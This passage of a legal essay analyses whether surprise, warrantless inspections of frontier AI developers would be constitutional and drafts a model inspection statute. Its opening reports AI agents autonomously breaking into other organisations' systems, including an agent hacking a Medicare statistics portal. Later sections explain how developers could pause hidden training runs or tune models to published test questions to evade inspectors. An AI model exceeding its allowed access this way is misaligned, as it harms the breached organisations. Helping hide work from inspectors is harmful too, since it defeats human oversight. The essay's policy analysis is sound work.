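Courts have not required much to show a substantial government interest. Car theft was enough in *Burger*, and in *Patel* Justice Sotomayor assumed that the hotel ordinance met this requirement, though the Court struck it down. An AI agency would have more alarming evidence. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

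The best documented case comes from Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

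*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the government. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed a public mailbox that officials checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Australian government staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach after nine days.

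In May, Google's models entered three companies' systems during security tests run by a contractor called Irregular. Irregular said it told the AI companies in late July, according to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google informed the three victims, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google decided the hacks did not require public disclosure, and that the public learned of them in September only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents, though that figure does not show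 how many were serious.

A judge would have little trouble finding a substantial government interest in these incidents, but they are much weaker evidence that inspections need to be a surprise. An inspector who had walked into OpenAI unannounced in July would have found no record of the Medicare breach, because the company's security team only discovered it in August, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The team had a written record by 12 August, and an inspection after that could have found it. But if an agency had told OpenAI in late August that inspectors were coming in a week, OpenAI would most likely have sent its email sooner. The incidents are good evidence that companies are slow to look for problems and slow to report them. None of them involves a company destroying evidence before a visit, which the mine operators' record suggested to the Senate committee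 in *Dewey*.

### What a developer could hide

The need for surprise depends on what could disappear between the notice and the visit. In *Biswell*, Justice White contrasted building faults, which change slowly, with guns, for which a warrant requirement "could easily frustrate inspection". A frontier developer has some things that could disappear quickly, like guns, and others that change slowly, like building faults.

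An undeclared training run is about as easy to hide as a gun. Engineers save copies of a model during training so that they can restart after a fault. They could use the same copies to stop a run before inspectors arrived, run a declared job on the chips, and resume the next day. The inspectors would see thousands of busy chips, as they expected, and without activity logs they could not easily tell which job had been running the night before.

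Surprise inspections would help only against fairly large computing runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a high-end AI chip. That work used around 10^21 operations, 100,000 times less than the 10^26 threshold in several AI laws. Scher, writing about how countries could enforce a ban on such research, considers computing on that scale effectively undetectable. An unannounced visit would also be unlikely to find it, since eight chips fit in one server.

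A model that a company uses only internally is also easy to hide, because someone could withdraw the staff's access in minutes and move the files elsewhere. The Medicare breach came from an internal model, so such models are among the most important things for an inspector to find. Employees would still remember using the model. A company might get hundreds of them to keep quiet, but any of them could contact the government, and a law could pay them to do so. Scher points to the federal programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

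Records fall somewhere in between. An engineer can delete an alarming test result almost at once, but forging a convincing false result takes longer because it has to agree with the compute logs, the test transcripts and staff messages from the time. The FBI agents who testified in the pornography case made a similar point about producers' records, which weakened the government's argument for surprise. A day's notice would therefore mostly help a company that wants to delete records, while a month's notice would also help one that wants to forge them.

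The size of a data centre is much harder to conceal. Wasil and colleagues describe ways to defeat satellites and power measurements, such as building underground, pumping the waste heat into a large body of water or putting the data centre inside a power plant. A company would have to make these construction decisions years in advance, so a week's warning of an inspection would not help it. Chip purchases also leave customs and financial records that the company does not control.

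Copies of records held by other people are similarly safe. A cloud company has records of which customer rented which chips, and a testing contractor has its own results, as Irregular did with the Gemini tests. The targets of a hack have server logs. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found what appeared to be attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. It also found failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada from May and June, which it could not confidently link to OpenAI. It did this without entering a developer's premises.

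The government would have a reasonable argument for surprise visits to look for hidden training runs, internal models and records that exist only on the developer's own machines. A law allowing surprise visits to count chips would be much harder to justify, because the chips would still be there the following week.

### The odds of catching a hidden run

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much surprise could matter. Suppose that a developer secretly trains a model for 90 days during one year, and that inspectors who are on site during the run will recognise it. If they make one unannounced visit on a random day, the chance that they arrive during the run is 90/365, or about 25 per cent. With four visits on independent random days, they miss the run only if all four fall on the other 275 days:

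chance of catching the run = 1 − (275/365)^4 ≈ 68 per cent

The agency can do a little better by visiting once each quarter, on a day it keeps secret. A 90-day run would overlap one or two quarters, and even if the developer timed it to best avoid a visit, the agency would have about a 74 per cent chance of catching it.

| Inspection programme | Chance of catching the 90-day run in progress |
|---|---|
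| One visit on a random day, without notice | 25% |
| Four visits on random days, without notice | 68% |
| One visit on a secret day in each quarter, without notice | At least 74% |
| Four visits on random days, without notice, by inspectors who recognise the run only half the time | 41% |
| Any number of visits, with enough notice to pause the run | Close to 0% |

Advance notice defeats the programme because a developer can pause a training run during each visit and lose little time. If there were four visits of two days each, the run would finish about eight days late. The developer might still leave saved copies of the model behind, and inspectors who knew where to look could find them, but they would no longer catch the run itself. Fixed inspection dates have the same defect, since a 90-day run would fit between visits 91 days apart.

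The developer can therefore be told how many visits to expect. A law could require exactly one visit per quarter, and each visit would still be a surprise as long as its date stayed secret. That predictability would help the government meet the third Burger condition, which concerns the certainty and regularity of inspections.

In the fourth row, halving the inspectors' ability to recognise a run reduces the chance of catching it from 68 to 41 per cent, even though every visit is still a surprise. It would therefore be a mistake to treat surprise as the main problem. An agency with too few engineers would lose much of the benefit of winning the right to inspect without a warrant.

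Tamper-resistant logs would affect the need for surprise more than any of this. If every chip recorded its jobs in a log that the developer could not alter and had to keep for at least a year, inspectors would find the run on their first visit after it started, even if the company knew they were coming, because pausing a job does not erase its record. They might still find it late. With one visit a year, a run that began the day after a visit would go unnoticed until 275 days after it finished, and by then the company might have been using the model for months. Announced visits every quarter would reduce the delay, and continuous monitoring would nearly eliminate it.

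Such logs are not yet practical. Wasil and colleagues caution that some of the hardware methods they discuss need more research and that nobody has established how well they work in the real world. Logs also cannot cover chips that the agency does not know exist. They still matter to the legal argument because the *Patel* majority asked whether the police had a less drastic way to get what they needed. A developer could say that Congress should require logs instead of surprise visits. The government can now reasonably reply that the logs are not ready, but that reply will weaken as the technology improves.

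### Ex parte warrants

The strongest objection is that even when an inspection must be a surprise, inspectors can still get a warrant. If they get it ex parte, the company is as unprepared as it would be for a warrantless inspection. Justice White relied on this point in *Barlow's*, and Justice Sotomayor relied on it again in *Patel*.

Besides the need for surprise, the Labor Department argued in *Barlow's* that having to appear before magistrates would be a crippling burden on an already overstretched enforcement programme, according to ELR's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011). The Court disagreed, because criminal investigators were used to getting warrants and most owners would consent anyway. Its answer is more convincing for AI, because the workplace law covered almost every employer in the country, whereas an AI agency might oversee ten companies. Four visits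 a year to each would require at most 40 warrant applications, less than one a week.

*Barlow's* has a weakness when applied to AI. Justice White had in mind an inspector who is turned away, gets a warrant and comes back. That works if the violation is a missing guard rail, but a frontier developer that refused entry could use the few hours before the inspector returned to pause a run or withdraw a model. An AI agency would therefore need a warrant before its first visit. The Supreme Court left open in 1967 whether agencies may get a warrant to inspect a business before being refused entry, so Congress would be wise to authorise it expressly.

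Because inspectors could get warrants in advance, a power to inspect without one seems to add only convenience. Judge Vratil reasoned similarly about the Kansas kennels. The government's best reply is that the Supreme Court has not always been so strict. In *Dewey* it held that Congress "could reasonably determine" that warrantless mine inspections were necessary, and in *Burger* it did not discuss ex parte warrants.

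A judge who followed *Dewey* would want to see what Congress knew when it decided that inspections had to be a surprise. For mines, Congress had a committee report about operators hiding hazards. For AI, it would have to hold hearings and find evidence that developers conceal things from inspectors, and the public record of 2026 contains little such evidence. A judge who followed *Patel* would probably rule against the government whatever the hearings produced, unless the government could explain why an ex parte warrant would not work.

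### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, allows the treaty's own inspectors to visit chemical plants in member countries. When Congress passed an act in 1998 to carry out the treaty in the United States, it required inspectors to get consent or a warrant before entering.

Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the government to give the owner written notice before any inspection. For a routine visit, notice must come within six hours of hearing from the treaty's staff, or as soon as possible after that. The government must then ask for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government applies to a judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. Wilfully refusing or obstructing an authorised inspection is unlawful, though presumably only once the owner has consented or a judge has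 issued the warrant.

The act gives the judge little discretion over administrative warrants for routine inspections. The government submits a sworn statement covering a fixed list of points. It must state, among other things, that the treaty covers the plant, that the treaty's staff chose the plant by the proper procedure, and what the inspectors will search. For most types of plant, it must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that calendar year. For the less sensitive types, there is a national limit of 20 inspections a year, and software picks some of the sites at random. If the statement covers every point, the judge must "promptly issue" the warrant.

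The act is stricter about challenge inspections, which happen when one country suspects another of cheating. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Scher notes that the treaty gives member countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, and that no country has ever requested one. But in the United States, the President may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security.

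The U.S. Code also bars inspectors from examining pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent must accompany each team, but officials from the workplace safety and environmental agencies may not, which prevents a treaty visit from becoming a general inspection of the plant. At an AI company, a rule excluding research data would keep inspectors from seeing most of the useful evidence.

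A developer's lawyer would cite this act to argue that if Congress could accept notice and warrants for factories that might make nerve gas, it can accept them for AI. But Congress chose to include these protections, and no court held that the Constitution required them. Legislators may have been unusually careful because the inspectors would come from an international body. Chemical plants are also closer to buildings than to guns, because tanks and pipes are hard to move and inspectors can take samples. Routine visits mainly check what the plant has already declared.

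The act's notice requirement would work badly for AI, because even six hours would be enough to pause a training run. The warrant procedure could be adapted more easily, since a judge could go through a similar list for an AI company in secret, before anyone told the company. An AI law could therefore borrow the sworn checklist, drop the notice and the request for consent, and still require a warrant.

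### A refused warrant in Texas

A recent case suggests that administrative warrants are not always available. In May 2025 the federal government asked a court in Texas for one so that immigration agents could search locked rooms at a business, arrest people without lawful status and investigate whether the employer was hiring them. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused, for reasons explained on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

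A federal appeals court had approved a warrant of this kind in 1981. Employers then faced no penalties for hiring workers without authorisation, so the court did not regard the search as criminal. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986, so Edison concluded that such a search was now "inherently criminal" and needed a criminal warrant based on probable cause. He also objected that the government wanted to search everywhere for anyone, and held that an administrative warrant cannot be used to seize people. He refused a second, similar application on 9 June.

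The ruling helps the case for warrants in one respect. Justice Clark predicted in 1967 that magistrates would rubber-stamp inspection requests, but this magistrate refused twice after hearing only the government's side.

It also creates a risk for an AI agency, because an AI safety law is likely to include criminal penalties, as the FRONTIER Act does for wilfully breaking an emergency order. If the agency suspected that a company was still using a model it had been ordered to switch off, a judge who agreed with Edison might treat the search as criminal and demand probable cause, so the administrative warrant would fail when the agency most wanted it.

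Government lawyers could argue that this makes warrantless inspection necessary, but if the visit is a search for evidence of a crime, the closely regulated exception is in doubt as well, although *Burger* tolerated a good deal of overlap between inspecting and policing. An agency with solid grounds for suspicion could also ask for a criminal warrant, which judges routinely issue ex parte. An agency acting on a hunch could not, so it would lose the advantage of surprise. Edison's ruling does not bind other judges, and it concerned a search for people, so it may not reach a scheduled inspection of a company's safety records.

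### Time and technical judges

The government's remaining reply is practical. Warrants take time, and the judges who issue them are not engineers.

The evidence on how long a warrant takes is mixed. The Kansas inspectors could sometimes get one in 15 minutes, but in Texas 20 days passed between the application and the refusal, which is more than a fifth of the 90-day run in the illustration above. Delay hardly matters for a planned visit, because the agency can apply weeks in advance without the company knowing. It matters when the agency gets a tip, for example from an employee who says a secret run will finish on Friday. If people were in immediate danger, inspectors could enter without a warrant under the ordinary emergency rule. A run that merely broke a licensing rule would probably not qualify, so the agency would depend on finding a judge quickly. Congress could reduce the delay by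 setting a deadline for decisions and keeping a judge on call.

A more serious worry is that magistrates may lack the expertise to judge a warrant request. A magistrate might have to decide whether inspectors may copy model weights, open an unreleased model or read engineers' notes about a new training method. A magistrate who did not understand the request might refuse it out of caution or approve whatever the agency wrote. The chemical weapons procedure avoids most of this problem for routine visits. A judge needs no knowledge of chemistry to check that a plant is on the list and has had no more than one routine inspection that year. A judge could as easily check that a company has trained a model above 10^26 operations and that its turn has come under the agency's plan.

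The scope of the search is harder to reduce to a checklist. Congress could send all these warrant applications to a few designated judges and let them appoint technical advisers who do not work for the agency. Even an imperfect judge has some value, because removing the warrant requirement would not make it easier to decide whether an inspector may copy the weights. The inspector would have to decide on the spot, unless the statute had already settled the question.

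## The limits an inspection law must contain

The third Burger condition requires an inspection law to be an adequate substitute for a warrant, so the legislature must settle in advance what a judge would otherwise decide. Courts have already applied this test to several inspection laws, and those cases show roughly how strict a law for frontier developers would have to be.

### Mines, guns and junkyards

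The mine law in *Dewey* leaves inspectors the least choice of any inspection law the Supreme Court has upheld. According to the Court's opinion, inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, and must return to check whether the operator has corrected earlier violations. These minimums do not protect an operator from too many visits, but they make it harder for inspectors to single him out because his competitors get the same required visits.

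The detailed safety standards also narrow the search. In his *Burger* dissent, Justice Brennan reasoned that a complete list of possible violations implicitly limits an inspection, because an inspector has no legitimate reason to look for anything else. He thought the junkyard law lacked this limit, since officers could search a yard even when the search could not uncover any violation of the regulations.

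If a mine operator refuses entry, the Secretary of Labor needs a court order, which a judge can issue before hearing the operator's side. PolicyRisk's *Title 30, Mineral Lands and Mining*, an annotated reprint of the statute, explains that a temporary order issued without notice to the operator lasts seven days.

Federal law limits how often agents can make routine inspections of gun dealers without a warrant, but sets no such limit for mines. The 1968 law at issue in *Biswell* let agents inspect a dealer's records and stock "at all reasonable times", with no limit on how often. Since the Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986, agents may make only one routine compliance inspection of a dealer without a warrant in any 12-month period. They can also inspect records and stock without a warrant to trace a particular gun in a criminal investigation, or when they are investigating someone other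 than the dealer. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the dealer has broken the gun law, they need a warrant from a magistrate to inspect for evidence of it.

Agents need more permission when they have more reason to search because, once they suspect a dealer, they are close to conducting a criminal investigation, which is when a judge's approval matters most. On a yearly visit, they have no suspect in mind. The Constitution did not require Congress to adopt the yearly limit, since the Court had already upheld the law without it.

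New York's junkyard statute did not set the number of visits, but it allowed them only during the dismantler's "regular and usual business hours" and limited them to a short list of items. Officers may still look beyond what such a law covers. In Joseph Burger's yard, they also examined a wheelchair and a walker, which turned out to have come from a stolen vehicle. Brennan pointed out that the statute covered neither. The U.S. Supreme Court majority did not decide whether taking them was lawful, because the New York courts had not ruled on that question.

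### The cannabis-shop case

In a dispute over hemp shops in New York, two courts read the same inspection law and disagreed about whether it has limits. Hemp comes from the same plant as marijuana but contains no more than 0.3 per cent THC, the intoxicating compound. Five licensed hemp sellers sued after officials searched their shops for illegal cannabis without warrants in 2024. Inspectors from the state's Office of Cannabis Management conducted some of the searches, bringing armed tax agents and state troopers with them. Deputies of the New York City Sheriff conducted others.

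Marcelle (2025), the trial judge in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*, described searches that looked little like regulatory visits. At a Manhattan shop, 15 to 20 armed officers in bulletproof vests confronted a single clerk. Inspectors searched back rooms, a basement and locked cabinets, and took products that the shop had marked as not for sale in New York. At a Brooklyn shop, deputies opened employees' personal lockers. Many products carried laboratory certificates that inspectors could have checked by scanning a code, but did not.

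Marcelle, a trial judge on the Supreme Court of Albany County, had no doubt that selling hemp and marijuana is closely regulated, but he found that the inspection scheme failed the third Burger condition. The provisions that let the state agency seize a seller's products and order it to stop did not limit the scope or timing of a search or the officers' discretion, and the agency had cited no regulation that did. Marcelle contrasted these provisions with another part of the same law, which required local governments to adopt procedures that would keep their inspections reasonable, regular and administrative.

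In January 2025 the judge issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It stopped the warrantless searches but let the state agency make reasonable inspections of the shops' retail space, with at most two inspectors. The inspectors had to be unarmed unless the agency had a documented security concern about the shop being inspected.

In *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, Woislaw (2025) welcomed the ruling on behalf of the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation. He warned that without limits on searches there is no check on "harassment and political targeting". This worry is more realistic for AI than for hemp, because an AI agency would oversee only a handful of companies, whose executives often argue in public with the politicians who would appoint the agency's leaders.

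On 11 June 2026 five judges of the Appellate Division's Third Department, an intermediate appeals court, unanimously reversed the injunction. The New York State Bar Association (2026) called the question "novel" in its digest of the decision. In *Matter of Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Board*, Corcoran (2026) found that the statute and the agency's regulations, read together, contained enough limits. The regulations define the places and kinds of items that inspectors may examine, warn licence-holders that police may accompany inspectors, and state whom inspectors may interview. Inspectors need probable cause to go further. The statute also lists the products they may seize.

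The ruling gives inspectors only limited support. The shops had challenged the law on its face, so they had to show that it was invalid in every application. Corcoran did not approve any of the searches. He held that the shops should first have contested them in the agency's hearings, although Marcelle had recorded that one shop won such a hearing and that sheriff's deputies then searched it anyway. Corcoran identified no limit on how often the state agency could visit, and he mentioned business hours only for inspections under local laws. The shops had relied only on the federal Constitution, and New York's constitution is stricter. According to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026), the shops' lawyer said they would take the case to the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court.

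Corcoran accepted limits found in regulations, citing a federal appeals court that had done the same, so Congress could probably leave some details of an AI inspection law to an agency. But an agency can rewrite its own regulations, so the important limits are safer in the statute. The statute should also be clear about who may inspect. Marcelle and Corcoran interpreted the same provision differently. Marcelle held that the sheriff had no power over shops with a state hemp licence, and Corcoran held that the sheriff did if a shop was selling products its licence did not cover.

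### Force and pretext

Under *Colonnade*, inspectors who meet a refusal must leave and use whatever remedy the statute provides, unless it expressly authorises forced entry. Legislatures have mostly accepted this. Mine inspectors who are refused need a court order. New York's cannabis inspectors can penalise an uncooperative shop but, on Corcoran's reading, cannot break into a locked cabinet. The Tenth Circuit noted that Kansas could seek an administrative warrant when a kennel owner turned its inspectors away. At an AI company, the equivalent of a locked storeroom will often be an encrypted drive, and the same reasoning should stop an inspector from bypassing the password.

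Pretext is harder to control than force, because it depends on why the inspectors came. *Burger* allowed inspections and police work to overlap a great deal. But Justice Blackmun noted that it was undisputed that the officers had acted solely under the inspection law, and that nothing suggested the visit was a pretext.

In an earlier New York case, *People v. Pace* (1984), officers searched a car salvage yard immediately after something made them suspect a crime there, and the state's Appellate Division refused to treat the search as an administrative inspection. The decision suggests that police may inspect a yard without a warrant because it is next on their list, even if they then find stolen cars, but generally need a warrant if they go because they already suspect that the cars are stolen.

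Courts can look at the inspectors' motives. Marcelle cited a 2020 decision in which the Ninth Circuit said that "actual motivations" matter in administrative searches. He was convinced that the officials in the hemp cases wanted contraband, partly because they had ignored the certificates and brought tax agents with no training in the hemp rules. Corcoran was unpersuaded, because the state said the inspections had produced no convictions and the shops could cite only one arrest, which led to no prosecution. This record is reasonable evidence of how the programme worked but weak evidence of its purpose, because officers can look for crimes without finding any.

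Criminal investigators could use a safety inspection of an AI company to read customers' conversations or an executive's messages. A statute can reduce that risk by keeping police out of the inspections and restricting what information inspectors may share.

### A model statute

The draft below combines these features for frontier developers. It assumes that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act or something similar, because an inspection power is justified only if there are duties for inspectors to check. "Under Secretary" means the Commerce Department official in that bill.

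1. Coverage. This Act applies to every very large frontier developer, at its offices and in the data-centre space that it controls. Each developer shall list these sites in its yearly disclosure statement. Every January the Under Secretary shall send each developer a copy of this Act.
2. Inspectors. Only technical staff of the Under Secretary may inspect, and they shall show identification on arrival. No police officer, criminal investigator or prosecutor may request or join an inspection.
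3. Routine visits. Inspectors shall visit each developer once in every calendar quarter, without notice, on a date and at a site that the Under Secretary draws by lot.
4. Extra visits. Inspectors may make one further visit after the developer reports a critical safety incident, after the deadline for correcting a violation has passed, or after the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against the developer. To visit for any other reason, they shall first obtain a warrant, which a judge may issue ex parte.
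5. Hours. Inspectors may be on site only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, for at most three days per visit.
6. Scope. Inspectors may examine only (a) the developer's chips and its compute logs for the past 12 months, (b) the safety framework and incident reports, (c) safety-test results and transcripts, (d) records of who has had access to model weights, and (e) the behaviour of models in use inside the company, which the developer's staff shall run on its own machines at the inspectors' request.
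7. Weights. No inspector may copy, photograph, transmit or remove model weights.
8. Secrecy. Inspectors shall keep what they learn confidential, except from colleagues who need it and from a court sitting in private. They may give evidence to prosecutors only if it shows a breach of federal AI law or an immediate danger to life. Unauthorised disclosure is a crime.
9. Refusal. Inspectors shall not use force or bypass a lock or password. If a developer refuses entry, the Under Secretary may apply to a federal judge with a sworn statement that the developer is covered and that section 3 or 4 permits the visit. The judge shall hear both sides and decide within 24 hours. Until then the developer shall not delete, alter or move anything in section 6. It owes no penalty for refusing unless it disobeys the judge's order.

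### Testing the draft against the cases

Sections 1 and 2 are easy to defend. The workplace safety law failed in *Barlow's* partly because it reached nearly every employer, whereas this draft covers a few companies that are already subject to rules specific to them. Giving those companies a yearly copy of the rules follows the practice for gun dealers in *Biswell*. Excluding police from inspections goes further than *Burger* requires.

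Section 3 sets a minimum number of inspections, as the mine law does, and a maximum, as the gun law does. This answers Brennan's complaint that the junkyard law set neither. The developer knows it will get exactly four routine visits each year, and the lottery prevents inspectors from choosing a company because its chief executive has annoyed the president.

The extra visits in section 4 are more open to legal challenge. The follow-up visit copies the mine law, so it should survive one. A visit after a reported incident creates a practical problem, because it gives companies that want to avoid inspectors a reason not to report. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare breach even without that incentive. The penalties for late reporting would have to be worse than the visit.

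The emergency-order visit comes closest to a criminal search, since the FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to break such an order wilfully. Blackmun's opinion in *Burger* supports allowing the visit without a warrant, because it held that an administrative scheme can overlap with criminal law. The Texas magistrate who refused the immigration warrants, and a Ninth Circuit panel concerned with motive, might disagree. A cautious drafter would require a warrant for this visit too.

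Section 5 sets fixed inspection hours because data centres operate day and night. Under the junkyard law's formula of regular business hours, inspectors could therefore arrive at three in the morning. With fixed hours, however, a developer could run a forbidden job at night, and inspectors would have to find it in the logs.

Section 6 matters most for a company whose valuable property is nearly all information, and it answers White's concern in *Barlow's* about searches of documents. The list leaves out email, legal advice, customers' conversations and general research notes. However, it includes records that developers may have no legal duty to keep, whereas the officers in *Burger* could examine only records that the law required junkyard owners to keep. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework and incident reports, but Congress should also expressly require developers to keep compute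 logs, test transcripts and access records. A developer would probably challenge item (e) first, because it goes well beyond what the officers did in *Biswell* and *Burger*, where they read books and examined stock.

No Supreme Court case on closely regulated industries requires sections 7 and 8. They help because a court also asks whether officials carried out a search reasonably, and taking a copy of the weights would create a risk of theft out of proportion to what an inspector could learn from it. The secrecy rules also settle in advance many of the privacy concerns that the mine operators in *Dewey* could raise only before a judge.

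Section 9 would do more than any other section to help the law withstand a court challenge. A developer can refuse an inspection, explain its reasons to a judge, and face no penalty unless it loses and still refuses. That satisfies *Patel*'s requirement of review before a penalty, and the sworn statement supplies the explanation that was missing from the Labor Department's court application in *Barlow's*. The law could therefore survive even if a court held that frontier AI is not closely regulated, or that warrantless visits are unnecessary, because the judge's order would serve the same purpose as an administrative warrant. Corcoran made a related point about the hemp shops, where refusal led to a citation and a hearing instead of an arrest.

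The drawback is a day's delay, during which a developer could pause a training run. The duty to preserve records reduces this problem, but only if the logs are reliable enough to reveal a breach. If Congress thought even a day too long, it could require the agency to get an ex parte warrant before every visit, which would protect surprise better than section 9 does.

### Removing the clauses

The table shows what would probably happen if Congress dropped one section and kept the rest. Every row except the last assumes that a court has found the largest developers closely regulated and accepted the need for surprise inspections. Without those findings, the draft would depend on section 9.

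| Change to the draft | Probable result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: inspectors may enter any business that uses AI | Unconstitutional | *Barlow's* |
| Section 2: any federal officer may inspect | Survives, but claims of pretext become stronger | *Burger* |
| Section 3: the agency chooses whom to visit and how often | Uncertain | *Burger* for, *Patel* against |
| Section 4: extra visits need no trigger or warrant | Uncertain, because the quarterly schedule no longer limits anything | *Burger* for, *Patel* against |
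| Section 5: no limit on hours | Probably unconstitutional, unless Congress substitutes "reasonable times" | *Biswell*, *Burger* |
| Section 6: inspectors may examine anything on site | Unconstitutional | *Barlow's* |
| Section 7: no ban on copying weights | Survives, though a developer could challenge a particular copy | None directly |
| Section 8: no secrecy duties | Survives, though a judge could impose them in a particular case | *Dewey* |
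| Section 9: no procedure on refusal | Survives, but inspectors still cannot force entry | *Colonnade* |
| Section 9: police may arrest anyone who refuses | Survives only if the industry is closely regulated | *Burger*, *Patel* |

Removing either section 1 or section 6 would invalidate the law. Without the coverage rule in section 1, the law would reach businesses that are not closely regulated. Without the list in section 6, an inspector could read every file in the building. Requiring a court order when a company refuses would not help much, because the judge would have no standard for telling a proper demand from an excessive one.

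The other sections matter more in combination. If Congress removed sections 2, 7 and 8, the law would be harsher but should still be constitutional, because it would keep a schedule, hours and a closed list. If Congress then removed section 3 and the limits in section 4, the law would still have business hours and a closed list but no rule about which companies inspectors visit or how often. That would make it roughly the same as the junkyard statute the Supreme Court upheld in 1987.

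*Patel* supports the opposite conclusion. The Los Angeles hotel ordinance was even narrower in scope than the junkyard law, but that did not make up for letting officers choose freely which hotels to search and when. A judge who followed *Patel* would strike the AI law down at this point, while one who followed *Burger* would probably uphold it unless the business-hours rule were also removed.

A New York inspection law would be more likely to fail under the state constitution than under the federal one. As Marcelle noted, the court in *People v. Scott* faulted the junkyard statute for lacking a "meaningful limitation" on the officers' discretion. Business hours and a closed list were not enough, so a New York law for inspecting AI companies would also need the fixed schedule and the procedure for refusals.

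## Inspecting models, logs and compute

The Supreme Court has upheld searches under the closely regulated exception only at physical premises, such as a gun dealer's storeroom, a quarry and a junkyard, but a frontier developer's most valuable property is a set of files. An inspector might want to read the developer's records, monitor its chips around the clock, test a model or copy the model's weights. The decided cases support reading records and, to a surprising degree, continuous monitoring. They give much less support for testing a model and almost none for copying its weights.

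Police may search, without a warrant, what an arrested person is carrying, but in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Court declined to extend that exception to the data on a phone, holding that officers generally need a warrant to search it. A phone can hold years of messages and photographs, far more than anything else in a pocket. A developer's lawyers would argue that its servers likewise hold far more than the pawnbroker's storeroom in *Biswell*.

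The government would answer that the exception has never depended on physical premises. In *Patel* the justices described closely regulated trades as ones where an owner can expect no privacy "over the stock of such an enterprise", and a model is a developer's stock much as rifles are a gun dealer's. Two appeals courts have also applied the *Burger* test to data. The Seventh Circuit used it in 2016 to uphold a federal rule that requires electronic logging devices in commercial trucks, and the First Circuit applied it in 2025 to location trackers on boats. The exception therefore probably covers digital objects. The concern about quantity in *Riley* then matters under the third *Burger* condition, because a server does not physically limit what an inspector can search, so the statute has to set the limits.

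### Reading records and testing a model

Case law gives the firmest support to inspecting records. Federal agents in *Biswell* looked at the dealer's books, and New York's law in *Burger* entitled officers to see the dismantler's police book. A compute log or a table of safety-test results is the same kind of record, though longer. The government's position is strongest for records that the law requires a company to keep, because the company knows from the start that officials may want to see them.

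Testing a model, unlike reading a record, produces information that nobody had before the inspection. The company's files cover only what its staff thought to ask, so a new test might show that the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who was lawfully in an apartment carried out a further search when he moved a stereo to read its serial number. By that reasoning, an inspector who may lawfully look at a model's files still needs separate authority to run the model.

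A government lawyer might cite *Jacobsen* to defend a narrow safety test of a model, but the comparison would help only if the test were designed to give one answer and nothing else. In *Jacobsen*, the Court held that a chemical test of white powder was not a search because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine. An open-ended conversation with a model can reveal far more than a yes or no, including fragments of its training data. The cases also differ because nobody may lawfully keep cocaine at home, whereas a company may own a model that can answer many chemistry questions.

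A better statute would expressly authorise testing and limit its subjects. If the agency published its questions, however, a developer could train the model to answer them safely without changing the rest of its behaviour. The junkyard law could specify what officers would look for without creating this problem. Congress could name the subjects, such as weapons and computer intrusion, and keep the questions secret.

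### Copying the weights

Inspectors can learn little from a model's weights alone because no single number in the file stands for a fact or a skill. When someone types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. An ability such as writing malicious software is spread across many weights and can be observed only when that calculation runs. Researchers can trace some concepts inside some models, but they cannot read a list of a model's abilities from the file.

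Without taking a copy, inspectors can check that a stored model is the one the company tested by asking the company to compute a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file, and it changes if any number in the file changes. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, while a common type of hash takes up 32 bytes and is of no use to a thief.

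Copying raises the question of seizure as well as search. Courts have not settled whether officials "seize" a file when they copy it and leave the original in place. But weights are valuable mostly because the developer has exclusive control of them, so a developer would have a good argument that copying them took away some of their value. By contrast, the officers in *Burger* copied identification numbers, which were worth nothing to anyone else.

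Copying the weights would also undo the limits on time, place and scope that the third Burger condition requires. An official who photographs a page of a register gets only that page, but one who copies the weights can run new queries on the model for years, in another building, with nobody from the company present. If prosecutors need the weights as evidence of a crime, they can ask a judge for a criminal warrant.

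### The lobster boats

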